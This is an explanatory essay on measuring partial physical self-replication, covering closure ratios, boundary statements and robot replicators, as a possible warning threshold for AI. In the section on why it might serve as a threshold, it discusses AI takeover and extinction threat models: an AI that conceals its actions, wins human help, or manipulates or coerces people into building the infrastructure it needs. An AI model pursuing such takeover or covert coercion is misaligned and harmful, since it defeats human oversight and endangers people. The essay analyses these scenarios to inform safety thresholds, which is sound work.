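# Measuring partial physical self-replication as a dangerous-capability threshold for AI

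## What physical self-replication is and why it might be a threshold

A machine system physically self-replicates when it builds a working copy of itself. Living cells also copy themselves. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals, grows and divides into two bacteria, each of which can divide again. No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials without people. But many machines make some of the parts for machines like themselves, and AI now directs a growing share of the design, machining and assembly involved. A body of theory nearly eighty years old underlies the questions of how much of their own replication such systems can already carry out, and whether a measure of that share could serve as a warning level for dangerous AI.

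### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

The mathematician John von Neumann asked what organisation a machine would need to build another machine like itself. He gave his first answer in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and expanded it in 1949 in lectures that his colleague Arthur Burks later edited for the book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Burks called the design "kinematic" because it deals with the movement, contact and joining of solid parts.

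Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes a machine floating on an endless lake among an unlimited supply of the same kinds of parts it is made from. In the version that Burks pieced together from listeners' notes, there are eight kinds: four that produce, pass on or block signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts on a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts. When a part bumps into the machine, the machine tests it to identify it. A girder, for instance, carries no signal, and a muscle shortens when stimulated. The machine keeps the parts it needs and throws the rest back.

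It has three working units, a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a control (C), and it carries a tape. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for one and a bare joint stands for zero, so the machine can make more tape from what floats in the lake. A tape holds the full description of some machine. Write φ(X) for the description of machine X. The constructor turns φ(X) and loose parts into X, the copier turns φ(X) and loose girders into a second φ(X), and the control switches the two on in the right order. Replication begins when the machine receives the tape that describes its own three units, φ(A + B + C):

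1. The control starts the constructor, which reads the tape and assembles a second A + B + C out of the floating parts. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. The control starts the copier, which duplicates the tape girder by girder.
3. The control inserts the duplicate into the new machine and cuts it loose.

The lake now holds two identical machines, each with its own tape:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

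In the 1949 version, the constructor uses up a tape as it reads, so the copier has to run first. If the copier leaves two tapes, the constructor uses up one, the offspring gets the other, and the parent has none left. Burks pointed out that the copier must leave three for the parent to reproduce again.

Von Neumann's design uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids an infinite regress of plans that contain their own plans. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, compares the design to a vast Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego. If the tape also describes another device, D, the machine builds D along with its own copy, which makes it a general-purpose factory as well.

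In ordinary manufacturing, a machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it. Von Neumann conjectured that machines below some critical number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves, a process that "can become explosive". He guessed that the number lies in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet had a proper definition of complication. It would be a mistake to apply his guess to real factories, but his conjecture raises the possibility that a system could progress gradually towards replication for a long time and then have sudden consequences.

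### What the model leaves out

Von Neumann told his audience that starting from finished parts means having "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He was thinking of how such parts arise from molecules. For an engineer the missing half is just as large, because someone has to mine the ore, refine it, draw the wire, grind the bearings and make the electronics. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, observe that the machine is supplied with parts that are already fairly sophisticated, much as a living cell is surrounded by oxygen, glucose and other nutrients.

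How sophisticated the supplied parts may be is a matter of judgement, and the choice greatly affects what counts as self-replication. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away. *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, describes an example from 2003, a robot that worked with a few assembly stations to put together a replica in 135 seconds from ready-made subsystems. That is a real feat of assembly, but the speed is no evidence that the robot could have made a motor. Von Neumann knew of no rigorous rule for choosing the parts, only common sense, and anyone who tries to measure replication faces the same choice.

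The model also lacks a power supply. Von Neumann set fuel and energy aside, perhaps meaning to add a battery to the list of parts later. The machine cannot maintain itself either, so damage from outside could easily stop it, as Taylor and Dorin note. Von Neumann soon turned to a more abstract model, in which patterns reproduce on a grid of cells, and died in 1957 without completing a full design for the kinematic one. Burks did not consider this a great loss. He thought the moving parts were too remote from real physics and chemistry to teach much about either, and that they complicated the study of control and logic, which was the model's purpose. The kinematic machine is good evidence that self-replication involves no contradiction, but whether its parts and power can be supplied from inside the system is an engineering question.

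### Production, growth, repair and replication

Machines that make things for machines are common, but most of them don't replicate. Freitas and Zachary (1981), writing about a proposed self-expanding factory on the Moon, gave definitions that still help distinguish the cases. A workshop full of machine tools is producing when it makes bicycle frames, because it turns useful material into useful goods without changing itself. It is repairing itself when it makes a new bearing for its own worn lathe, because it ends up no larger or more complex than its design requires. It is growing when it builds an additional lathe and installs it on its own floor. It is replicating only when it makes a complete second workshop.

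By this test, a factory that makes robots for sale counts as production rather than replication, even if robots do the work. It comes closer to replication the more its robots can build and run another such factory. Growth matters nearly as much as replication for safety, because a factory that keeps adding machines to itself gains productive capacity without making a separate copy.

Replication can also be unaided or assisted. In unaided replication, a machine copies itself from raw materials with no help. Jones and colleagues, who designed a 3D printer meant to make parts for more printers, call such a machine "autotrophic" (self-feeding, a term from biology). In assisted replication, the machine does some of the essential work, and people or other outsiders do the rest. Jones and colleagues also distinguish making parts from assembling them. A machine can be good at one and unable to do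 the other; von Neumann's machine, for example, does all of the assembly but makes no parts.

Their printer, the RepRap, is the reverse case, and an everyday example of partial replication. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic, including many of the plastic parts of another RepRap. Its motors and electronics are imported parts, meaning parts that the system cannot make and must be given. A person buys these and builds the second printer by hand from them and the printed parts. The second printer can then print parts for a third, again with a person's help.

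Jones and colleagues defend this dependence on the grounds that nearly every living species relies on others to reproduce. They quote Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which Butler observes that nobody says red clover lacks a reproductive system just because it needs the bumblebee, and counts the bee as part of that system. The argument is reasonable as biology, but it creates a problem for measurement, because almost any machine becomes a complete replicator once its human helpers count as part of it. A claim about how far a machine replicates therefore means little unless it specifies which people and things count as part of the system.

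### Copying a program and copying what it runs on

Software has been able to copy itself since at least 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli, a researcher visiting von Neumann's group in Princeton, ran experiments in which numbers in a computer's memory copied themselves into neighbouring places, competed and mutated. Taylor and Dorin call this logical, as opposed to physical, self-reproduction. An AI system that copies its files to another computer does something similar on a larger scale. The copy may be functional and may matter a great deal for security, but making it adds no chips, robots or power plants to the world, so such copies can multiply only as far as the existing hardware allows.

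Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure they depend on that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died (*Self-sufficient AI*, Planned Obsolescence, January 2026). At first, such a population might grow through software alone, by making its code more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same machines, but those gains would run out. To grow further, the AI systems would have to operate robots that mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. Even to maintain the population's size, they would have to repair and replace this infrastructure as it wore out.

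The definition covers deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run every power station but people still ran them, the sudden death of every human could leave the AI without electricity. Cotra regards including deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain soon after it becomes possible. It also means that testing an AI model in a laboratory could not settle whether a self-sufficient population exists without also examining the mines, factories and power grid.

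### Why it might serve as a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers precautions agreed in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them as the danger grows. AI developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds for several other dangers. A threshold is useful only if the ability is a step toward some serious harm and comes early enough for precautions to help.

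Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they could wipe out humanity and survive. AI runs on hardware that wears out. As long as people are needed to power, repair or replace that hardware, an AI that killed every human would also end itself.

Much of the argument depends on the final clause. A post on the AI Impacts blog considers the same dependence on a human supply chain and concedes that it restrains only an AI with long-term goals, for which survival is useful. The post adds that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI might also misjudge how well it could manage without humans.

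Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a related requirement in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. They concluded that it would need the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last of these because some people would still be alive after society began to collapse, and killing them would take further action. This reasoning applies even to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. The requirement is weaker than Cotra's definition, because an AI with enough spare parts and fuel to last until no humans were left would meet it without being able to build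 new chips.

A more serious difficulty for the threshold is that AI could cause a catastrophe short of extinction. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra acknowledges that AI systems might take over the world, and keep control of it, while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, makes the same point with a historical example in which the Dutch judged further resistance meaningless after about 1,150 deaths in a population of nine million. Taking control requires breaking resistance, which takes far less than killing everyone and could leave a workforce alive to keep the power stations running.

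A threshold set at complete self-sufficiency could therefore trigger precautions too late. Cotra warns against delaying safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists. She proposed the milestone as something to forecast, and using it to trigger precautions goes beyond her proposal. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who expects it to arrive decades later than she does, she called it "a pretty late milestone" and suggested that weaker versions would be more useful to policymakers. Cotra and Lee discuss one weaker version in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*: how many people a given population of AI systems would still need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow the AI's directions.

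No one has achieved full physical self-replication, with or without AI. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) write in *Artificial life* that factories in which robots build other robots have never existed outside fiction. This is true of factories that reproduce themselves from raw materials, but it is too strong if it also covers robots working on robot production lines, since the Japanese firm Fanuc announced such a plant in 1980, with about 100 supervisors. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that removing all the people would still cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector.

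Her figure is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but it doesn't measure partial progress. If everyone leaves, a farm with tractors produces nothing, just like a farm with wooden ploughs, even though machines do far more of its work. Similarly, a factory that made all but one of its essential components would score the same as a factory that made none. The practical question is how to measure the share of the work that machines already do.

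## Fixing the boundary of the system and its permitted inputs

Any such share is a share of some total, and whoever measures it has to choose the total first. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, puts this into a formula. Take a set of machines M₀ and a set of resources R₀, and let G(M₀, R₀) stand for the machines that M₀ produces by working on R₀. The set M₀ is self-replicating if some R₀ exists for which

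G(M₀, R₀) = M₀

Anyone who claims that a factory replicates has to say what belongs in M₀ and what belongs in R₀. They also have to say how closely the new machines must match the old ones, because the equals sign doesn't specify this. The formula has no obvious term for the people who run the machines. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) goes further and argues against treating self-replication as a yes-or-no property.

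### Which machines are inside

A lathe can cut round parts, but it can't cast its own bed or wind its own motor, so it can't make a second lathe by itself. A workshop that also has a foundry, a milling machine and a coil winder might be able to make another lathe, and perhaps more of every machine it contains. In 1980 a NASA team studying a self-replicating factory for the Moon therefore distinguished two designs, which Freitas and Merkle describe. In "unit replication", a single machine makes a complete copy of itself, as a bacterium does. In "unit growth", a population of specialist machines, none of which can copy itself, together make every kind of machine in the population. Gitik's function similarly takes sets of machines, because several robots may have to work together to produce a new one.

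George Friedman, research director of the Space Studies Institute, thought that too much of the literature pictured a replicator as one compact machine. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called it more practical to imagine a large, distributed set of cooperating elements, like a modern factory. That makes sense for industry, where firms often spread their equipment across several sites. But moving the boundary outward counts a supplier's work as the system's own, so the measured share of work the system does itself rises even though no machine has gained any ability. For example, if a robot factory merges with the plant that supplies its gearboxes, it will be counted as making its own gearboxes. To compare one year with the next, an assessor needs a fixed list of machines, or at least has to recalculate the earlier figure whenever the list changes.

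### What counts as feedstock

Jones and colleagues define self-manufacturing as a machine's ability to make some or all of its parts from raw materials. They ask whether an etched circuit board counts as a raw material, or only the plain copper-coated sheet it is made from, or only the copper, glass and epoxy resin in that sheet. Their test is what a reasonable person would say.

The reasonableness test works well enough for circuit boards. RepRap's *Category:Vitamin*, the printer project's own list, puts standard boards among the imported parts. The test works less well for a reel of magnet wire or a bar of tool steel, which any machine shop buys routinely but which come from long industrial chains. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about those, so a written list is safer.

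Copying means very little if the supply of parts is rich enough. Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, calls such a supply the "soup of nutrient parts". He writes that replication becomes relatively easy if a machine can find its own complex subassemblies on a warehouse shelf. For space settlement, he wanted machines that start from chemical elements, or at least from minerals. In a discussion printed alongside Friedman's article, Tihamer Toth-Fejel gave an extreme example of the easy case, a row of identical robots with only the first one running. It switches on the second and passes on the same command, so "turned on robots" multiply down the row. Gitik excludes empty cases of this sort by requiring that no machine appear among the resources that produced it. This rule excludes Toth-Fejel's example only if a robot counts as the same machine whether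 it is on or off.

Freitas and Merkle argue that a replicator isn't cheating when it uses ready-made parts, since living things do the same, and they consider a machine that could do without such parts a possible threat to public safety. They also quote the roboticist Aristides Requicha, who observes that the final act of replication may be trivial compared with making the components. These points are compatible, because a machine that assembles finished parts may truly replicate and still leave most of the industrial work to others.

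J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, devised an example in which the choice of feedstock alone determines how self-replicating a system is judged to be. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two versions of a nanofactory, an imagined factory that builds products out of molecules. The first version takes in canisters of acetylene gas, turns the gas into standard "nanoblocks" in its early stages, and assembles the blocks into products in its last stage. The second version has only the last stage and takes in cassettes of finished blocks.

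Hall estimates that the second machine has perhaps a tenth of the first one's functionality, yet only the second can readily copy itself. It only assembles blocks into the right patterns, so a designer has a good chance of building the whole machine out of blocks. The first machine's early stages are fixed equipment that only makes blocks. Hall estimates that the machine would need about 100 times as much mechanism to build that equipment too. Both machines can make exactly the same range of products, which includes the second machine but not the first.

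Hall took this as a reason to reject replication as a test of risk, but giving both machines the same feedstock partly solves the problem for measurement. Starting from acetylene, the second machine makes nothing, while the first can make its own final stage but not its block-making equipment, so the ranking reverses. This reversal depends on whether block-making equipment can itself be made of blocks, not on Hall's figures of a tenth and a hundredfold, which are guesses about machines that nobody has built.

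### Robots that assemble finished parts

The physical machines that have copied themselves so far resemble Hall's second nanofactory. Lionel and Roger Penrose reported the first known one in 1957. Freitas and Merkle describe its blocks as having two shapes, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber, and sliding along a track without being able to pass each other. Shaking the track from side to side makes loose blocks collide without linking. If the track also holds a linked AB pair, the same shaking links loose blocks into more AB pairs, and a BA pair likewise produces more BA pairs.

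The Penroses called the starting pair a seed, and wrote ground rules to separate this behaviour from an ordinary chain reaction. The copy had to come together from simpler units. The same units had to allow more than one design, and only the design already present could multiply. Lionel Penrose later devised a version with two linked columns of five blocks each. It picks up two more columns, and when the second joins, the original pair splits in the middle, leaving two pairs. The blocks are cut outside the system, and the energy of the shaking also comes from outside.

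The 2003 robot by Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian built a replica of itself in 135 seconds. It had only four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. Freitas and Merkle recount that the replica's parts lay at known places on a surface two metres by three. The robot followed painted lines to the right tread, gripped it, carried it to the controller and pushed it into place, then did the same with the left tread and the gripper. Magnets and shaped blocks helped align the pieces. The replica switched itself on 20 seconds later and drove to the starting point to begin building its own replica. In more than 20 trials, Suthakorn noted only slight grasping errors when parts were out of position.

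This machine was reliable and worked without anyone steering it, but Suthakorn and Chirikjian themselves hold that a truly self-replicating robot would ideally assemble all its subsystems from the most fundamental components. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) came slightly closer to this ideal with a robot that assembled a copy of itself from six simpler subsystems. Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues (2005) used a supply of robotic cubes in *Self-reproducing machines*.

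Work since 2024 has made the modules more versatile. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built battery-powered bars, 28 centimetres long, that crawl by lengthening and shortening and join at their magnetic ends. Six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which merged and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and went about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope. This is growth rather than replication, but the paper defines the system's boundary unusually carefully. A robot may receive active physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robots or robot parts, with no new types of component.

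Even so, the rule does not exclude all outside help. The folding step was more likely to succeed if the structure crawled off a ledge and leaned against an obstacle, so the team built both into the test course. The rule allows them because they count as passive surroundings. A person at a keyboard also controlled the bars in every physical experiment. The rule covers physical support but does not address outside control.

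*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes modular robots that made complete copies of themselves. Each module contains a battery, a microcontroller and two motor-driven joints, and either end can dock with any other module. A five-module robot, called a seal, moved to five loose modules in turn and attached them to itself. The new modules then folded into a second seal and broke away. A three-module robot copied itself in the same way. An operator chose every forward step and turn from a browser window and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. The team reports one success for each body shape.

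Unlike the 2003 robot, these machines need no painted lines or fixed places for their parts, and they use a single module design for two bodies. The older robot, however, navigated on its own, repeatedly. In both cases the motors, batteries and electronics are supplied ready-made, so 23 years of progress in assembly have not much changed what the robots can make. The next steps in view would not change it much either. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents a lattice-building robot made from four main types of module. Its designers intend it eventually to assemble more robots like itself, also from modules.

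Simulated replicators can be built from more basic parts than physical ones, but their environment is also easier. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates six kinds of machine that sort, copy and build until they have reproduced the whole set, using five types of block. The supply of blocks is essentially unlimited, and there is no gravity or viscosity. The number of block types also depends on whether variants are counted separately. One type, the Mover, expands to push its neighbours, and it can point in any of six directions and act at any of ten times, which gives up to 60 variants.

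### Whether people are inside

According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, most published designs either take complex subsystems as "raw material" or fail because starting from natural inputs is too complex. However, two existing systems seem to have managed to start from natural inputs, and Freitas and Merkle cite both to support the view that closure, a system's ability to supply everything its copy needs, can be complete.

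Henry Ford began building the River Rouge complex outside Detroit in 1918. His ships brought it iron ore, timber and limestone from his own mines, mills and quarries. The plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and turned out finished cars and tractors. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in the fabrication and assembly of parts, but that figure is for cars. To replicate itself, the Rouge would have had to make its own blast furnaces, rolling mills, presses and machine tools, and its success with cars is no evidence of how much of that equipment it could make.

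The other system is the whole American economy, which does make factory equipment. Friedman argued that the set of all factories in the United States can clearly produce more of its own kind, "or where else did they come from?" Some of their machines came from abroad, so the argument is sounder for the world economy than for one country. It is hard to dispute for the world economy, but the system then includes every factory and everyone who works in one. In the fuller passage in Freitas and Merkle, Friedman himself claims an existence proof only for factories with human intervention, and says there is none without it except the analogy with living things.

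Critics objected that such an economy depends on human reproduction and would soon cease without it. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine abolished ageing, an economy of people who never had children could persist indefinitely. They add that an economy that produces all of its own structure should be called "self-replicating" whether people or machines control it.

The reply about ageing deals only with survival. Ageless workers might keep one economy going, but a second economy of the same size would need a second workforce, and nobody would be having the children to staff it. The other reply is a choice of definition. That definition is reasonable for showing that factories can make every kind of machine that factories need, but it is much less useful for judging AI, because people in factories load, fit, clean and repair things as well as control them.

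Freitas and Merkle use the American economy as proof only of matter and energy closure, meaning that a system can supply its own materials, parts and power. For information closure, the ability to direct the whole process, they point to computer viruses that spread by themselves. The comparison is weak because a virus only has to direct the copying of a file, which is a far smaller job than running a steelworks.

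Freitas and Merkle quote Evan Malone's question of whether a factory in which humans carry out an AI's commands is more or less self-replicating than one in which humans command robots. If the people are inside the boundary, the two factories are equally self-replicating. If the people are outside, the first factory lacks physical labor and the second lacks direction, as the robots in *Robotic Budding* do on a small scale. Since dependence on people might help restrain a dangerous AI, a measurement made for safety should put people outside the boundary and record their physical work and their decisions as separate inputs.

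### How good the copy must be

No machine can keep making perfect copies forever, because information picks up errors as it passes from copy to copy. Jones and colleagues therefore define "replication" in engineering terms, as making a copy that falls within specified tolerances and works as well as the original. They use "reproduction" for approximate copying that includes errors. The difference matters over several generations. If a robot arm places parts to within a tenth of a millimetre and its copy is accurate only to half a millimetre, the copy may still do useful work but be too imprecise to build a third arm.

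Zhang and colleagues write part of their standard as mathematics. They represent each robot as a graph, with a point for every module and a line for every connection, and require the graphs of parent and offspring to match the intended design. They add that a match isn't sufficient, because a flat, unfolded body has the same graph as a finished one. They also record where the modules end up. For a robot of n modules,

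σ = (original modules in the parent + collected modules in the offspring) ÷ 2n

Their robots scored 1, which means the parent gave none of its own modules to the offspring. The same check would be useful for a factory, which could otherwise equip a "copy" with machines it already owned.

A copy can also pass every inspection and still be unable to make a copy of itself. The NASA team recommended a fertility test, in which the copy has to make another copy. Freitas and Merkle report that the 2003 robot passed this test, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried it with theirs.

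### A boundary statement for one factory

Suppose a factory makes industrial robot arms, and an AI system in a distant data centre directs similar arms to do most of the work. The factory and its numbers are invented, but an assessor could fill in the same entries for a real factory.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Machines inside | 60 robot arms, 20 machine tools, 4 metal printers, the carts and conveyors that link them, and the control computers on site |
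| Outside | The building, the power grid, every supplier, and the data centre, whose instructions count as an outside input |
| Feedstock | Steel and aluminium in bars and sheets, plastic pellets, copper wire, lubricants and grid electricity |
| Imported parts | Every other physical item that comes through the gate, including chips, circuit boards, magnets and bearings |
| People | Outside; the factory logs their hours of physical work and their hours of decision-making separately |
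| The copy | A second set of all the machines inside, within the tolerances of the original drawings and with no machine transferred from the first set |
| Time allowed | 12 months |
| Fertility test | The second set makes a third under the same rules |

If the feedstock entry also included motors, gearboxes and circuit boards, making an arm would mostly be assembly, and the factory would look much more like a complete replicator. If the entry listed only iron ore and bauxite, the same factory couldn't make any metal parts, because it has no smelter.

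## Calculating a closure ratio

With a boundary statement in hand, an assessor can list everything a copy needs and mark the items that the system makes for itself. The closure ratio compares the two:

closure ratio = what the system supplies ÷ what a copy needs

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory, reduce closure to whether a factory's output equals or exceeds its own components and input needs. If it falls short, the factory cannot fully replicate on its own. This test gives only a yes or no answer. To calculate a percentage, the assessor also has to decide how much each part counts, because the parts of a machine differ.

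Suppose a copy needs nᵢ parts of type i, the system can make aᵢ of them in the time allowed, and each part of that type has a weight wᵢ. Then

C = Σ wᵢ × min(aᵢ, nᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ × nᵢ

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. It stops a surplus of one part from hiding a shortage of another, since a thousand spare brackets don't replace a missing motor. (Freitas and Zachary apply a similar cap, element by element, to the materials a factory could extract from lunar soil.) A weight of 1 for every part gives closure by part count. If the weight is a part's mass or price, the formula gives closure by mass or by value. Closure by part type needs its own rule: each type counts once, and only if the system can make as many of that part as the copy needs.

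### Four ratios for one robot cell

Take an invented robot cell, a small group of machine tools with a robot arm to load them and assemble the results.

| Unit | A copy needs | The cell makes | The cell imports | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part count | 2,000 | 1,880 | 120 | 94% |
| Part types | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Mass | 1,000 kg | 940 kg | 60 kg | 94% |
| Value | $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | 35% |

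All four ratios describe the same machines at the same time. The ratio by count is high because the cell makes the parts that recur, an average of about 12 of each type, and imports only two or three of each type it can't make. The ratio by value is low because an imported part costs about $540 on average and one the cell makes costs about $19. The count and mass ratios agree only because of the numbers I chose.

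 In a real machine they could easily differ.

Part count is the easiest figure to check because it comes straight from the parts list. It also partly reflects the work of assembly, since the system or its helpers must handle and fit every part. But if the cell makes screws, a design scores higher just by using more of them.

Closure by part type is closer to a measure of ability, because raising it requires the cell to make a type of part it could not make before. But it is hard to decide what counts as a type. Freitas and Merkle note that a device built atom by atom from all 92 natural elements would have only 92 types of part, while a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000. Their own design for a molecular assembler might have about 100 part types by one way of counting and two by another. Comparing closure between years therefore requires a fixed catalogue of types.

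Space engineers favour measuring closure by mass because mass matters most when transport is expensive. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a related figure, the "Tukey Ratio", which is the mass of outside supplies in a given period divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication requires. A fully closed system scores zero. The robot cell scores 6 per cent if only imported parts count as outside supplies, and 100 per cent if purchased steel and plastic count too, because none of its material originates inside the cell. Local soil and cargo from Earth are easy to tell apart on the Moon, but a factory on Earth buys nearly everything, so its ratio depends heavily on what the boundary statement lists as feedstock.

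Measuring closure by value gives the most weight to parts such as chips and precision motors, which weigh little but take a lot of work to make outside the cell. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to the cell. If suppliers doubled their prices, the cell's closure by value would fall from 35 to 21 per cent even though its capabilities had not changed. The assessor must also estimate prices for parts the cell makes that nobody has sold.

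The best unit depends on the purpose. Gitik lists the number of robots, their mass, their cost and their build time as possible criteria for choosing a seed, the initial set of machines from which a colony grows. Closure by type is probably the most useful single figure for judging whether an AI-run factory could manage without its suppliers, with closure by value as a check. Neither figure replaces the list of imported parts, because even at 94 per cent closure by count, the cell can't finish a single copy without a delivery.

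### Materials, power and control

All four ratios concern parts, so they measure only matter closure. Freitas and Gilbreath also require energy closure and information closure, because a copy needs power and instructions.

The ratio for energy closure is the energy the system generates divided by the energy it uses to make a copy. The robot cell runs on grid electricity, so it scores zero. The NASA team planned a lunar factory with a roof of solar cells that would expand with the factory floor.

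Information closure has no such natural unit. The size of the instructions is easy to measure but is a poor guide to closure, because storing a plan is much easier than noticing that a drill has snapped and working out what to do about it. Freitas and Zachary estimated that describing a 100-ton lunar seed factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory stick. A log of who or what made each decision would be more informative.

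Averaging the three makes little sense, because copying stops if any one of them is completely missing. They also affect one another. Suppose an AI in a distant data centre directs the cell. If the boundary excludes the data centre, the cell lacks information closure, even when no person gives it orders. Extending the boundary to include the data centre fixes that but lowers matter closure, because a copy then needs a second data centre, full of chips that the cell can't make.

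A closed factory, in Freitas and Gilbreath's sense, takes in materials and energy from its surroundings, and it gathers and manages them itself. This answers the thermodynamic objection that a truly isolated system could not replicate without breaking physical law. The objection is correct about isolated systems, but it doesn't apply to a factory with these inputs.

### Every part, enough parts, fast enough

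A machine that can make one good gear may still be unable to make all the gears in a copy of itself, so Freitas and Gilbreath test closure in three stages. A system has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of part, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough.

If the robot cell casts brackets in a mould that breaks after 200 castings, and it can't make another mould, it can't supply a copy that needs 300 brackets. It passes the qualitative test for brackets but fails the quantitative one. Machine time can also lower the ratio. If each of the 1,880 parts the cell can make needs five hours on the same grinding machine, the full set needs 9,400 hours, but a year has only 8,760. Even without stoppages, the cell would finish only 1,752 parts within a 12-month limit, and its closure by count would be 88 per cent rather than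 94.

The NASA team applied these tests to eleven factory functions, including mining, transport, storage, making parts, inspection and repair. Engineers would add machines where a function failed on kind or number, and allow more time or change the design where it failed on speed. They would then repeat the whole procedure to remove surplus capacity. The team admitted the method was cumbersome.

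Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Every correction changes the wording, which changes the count. Lee Sallows wrote such a sentence, so the circularity can be resolved, but it takes many rounds of adjustment.

### When the machines need machines

*First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley, 1980) recounts that a member of NASA's advisory council once asked why engineers didn't simply program a computer-controlled lathe to reproduce itself, since a lathe, "properly operated", can produce a lathe. The difficulty is supplying everything else the new lathe requires. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory must make all its own components and all the tools needed to make them, and those tools have components too. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of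 Taylor and Dorin's history, traces the issue to the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who called it the "fixed point problem of components".

Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for the process to end. If making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the design never closes. If it requires fewer than one, the design converges on a finite set. The reason is the behaviour of a geometric series. Let m be the number of missing part types at the start and r the average number of new missing types that come with the equipment for making each one. The total number of types that the system must learn to make is

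m + mr + mr² + … = m ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The robot cell starts with 50 missing part types. In each round, its engineers add equipment to make every type still missing, but that equipment contains other parts that the cell can't yet make.

| Round | Missing types, r = 0.6 | Closure by type | Missing types, r = 1.2 | Closure by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 75% | 50 | 75% |
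| 1 | 30 | 87% | 60 | 77% |
| 2 | 18 | 93% | 72 | 78% |
| 3 | 11 | 96% | 86 | 79% |

At r = 0.6, the cell needs to master 125 types in all, and the finished system has 275. At r = 1.2, the list of imports grows without end, yet closure by type still rises towards about 83 per cent. An assessor who reported only the percentage would record steady progress by a system that was getting further from independence. An assessment should therefore report the number of missing types alongside the ratio.

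In practice, r varies with the technology. Chirikjian, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, prefers casting for a lunar factory because castings can be used to make new moulds, which then make new castings. If the factory used laser sintering, which fuses powder with a laser, it would have to reproduce the laser. Chip-making is harder still. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine has roughly 35,000 times the mass of the few ounces of chips inside it, and that at one chip a minute it would take about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, without having made a second machine.

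This helps explain why *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes nearly full closure as vastly easier than full closure. A factory that imports its chips avoids the heavy equipment for making them. This advantage is temporary because imports grow with the number of machines. At 60 kg of imports per copy, a thousand robot cells would have needed 60 tonnes of imported parts.

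In *Self-replicating systems*, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argue that the process must end because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which are made by a finite number of operations, which are carried out by a finite number of machines. They add that there are fewer machines than parts because one machine can make several kinds. This is doubtful, because a single gear may pass through a saw, a lathe, a cutter and a furnace. The main conclusion still holds, but it puts no useful limit on the size of the set of machines. A finite set could be as large as world industry, and Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

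### Degree of self-replication

A closure ratio gives little credit for difficult assembly. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, uses a measure that he and his colleagues developed for this purpose:

degree of self-replication = system complexity ÷ part complexity

If the parts differ widely, Chirikjian uses the most complex one the system receives from outside. A robot scores higher if it builds itself from many simple pieces than if it joins a few elaborate modules. He suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions and the artificial replicators built so far in the tens or hundreds. These figures are illustrative orders of magnitude, not measurements.

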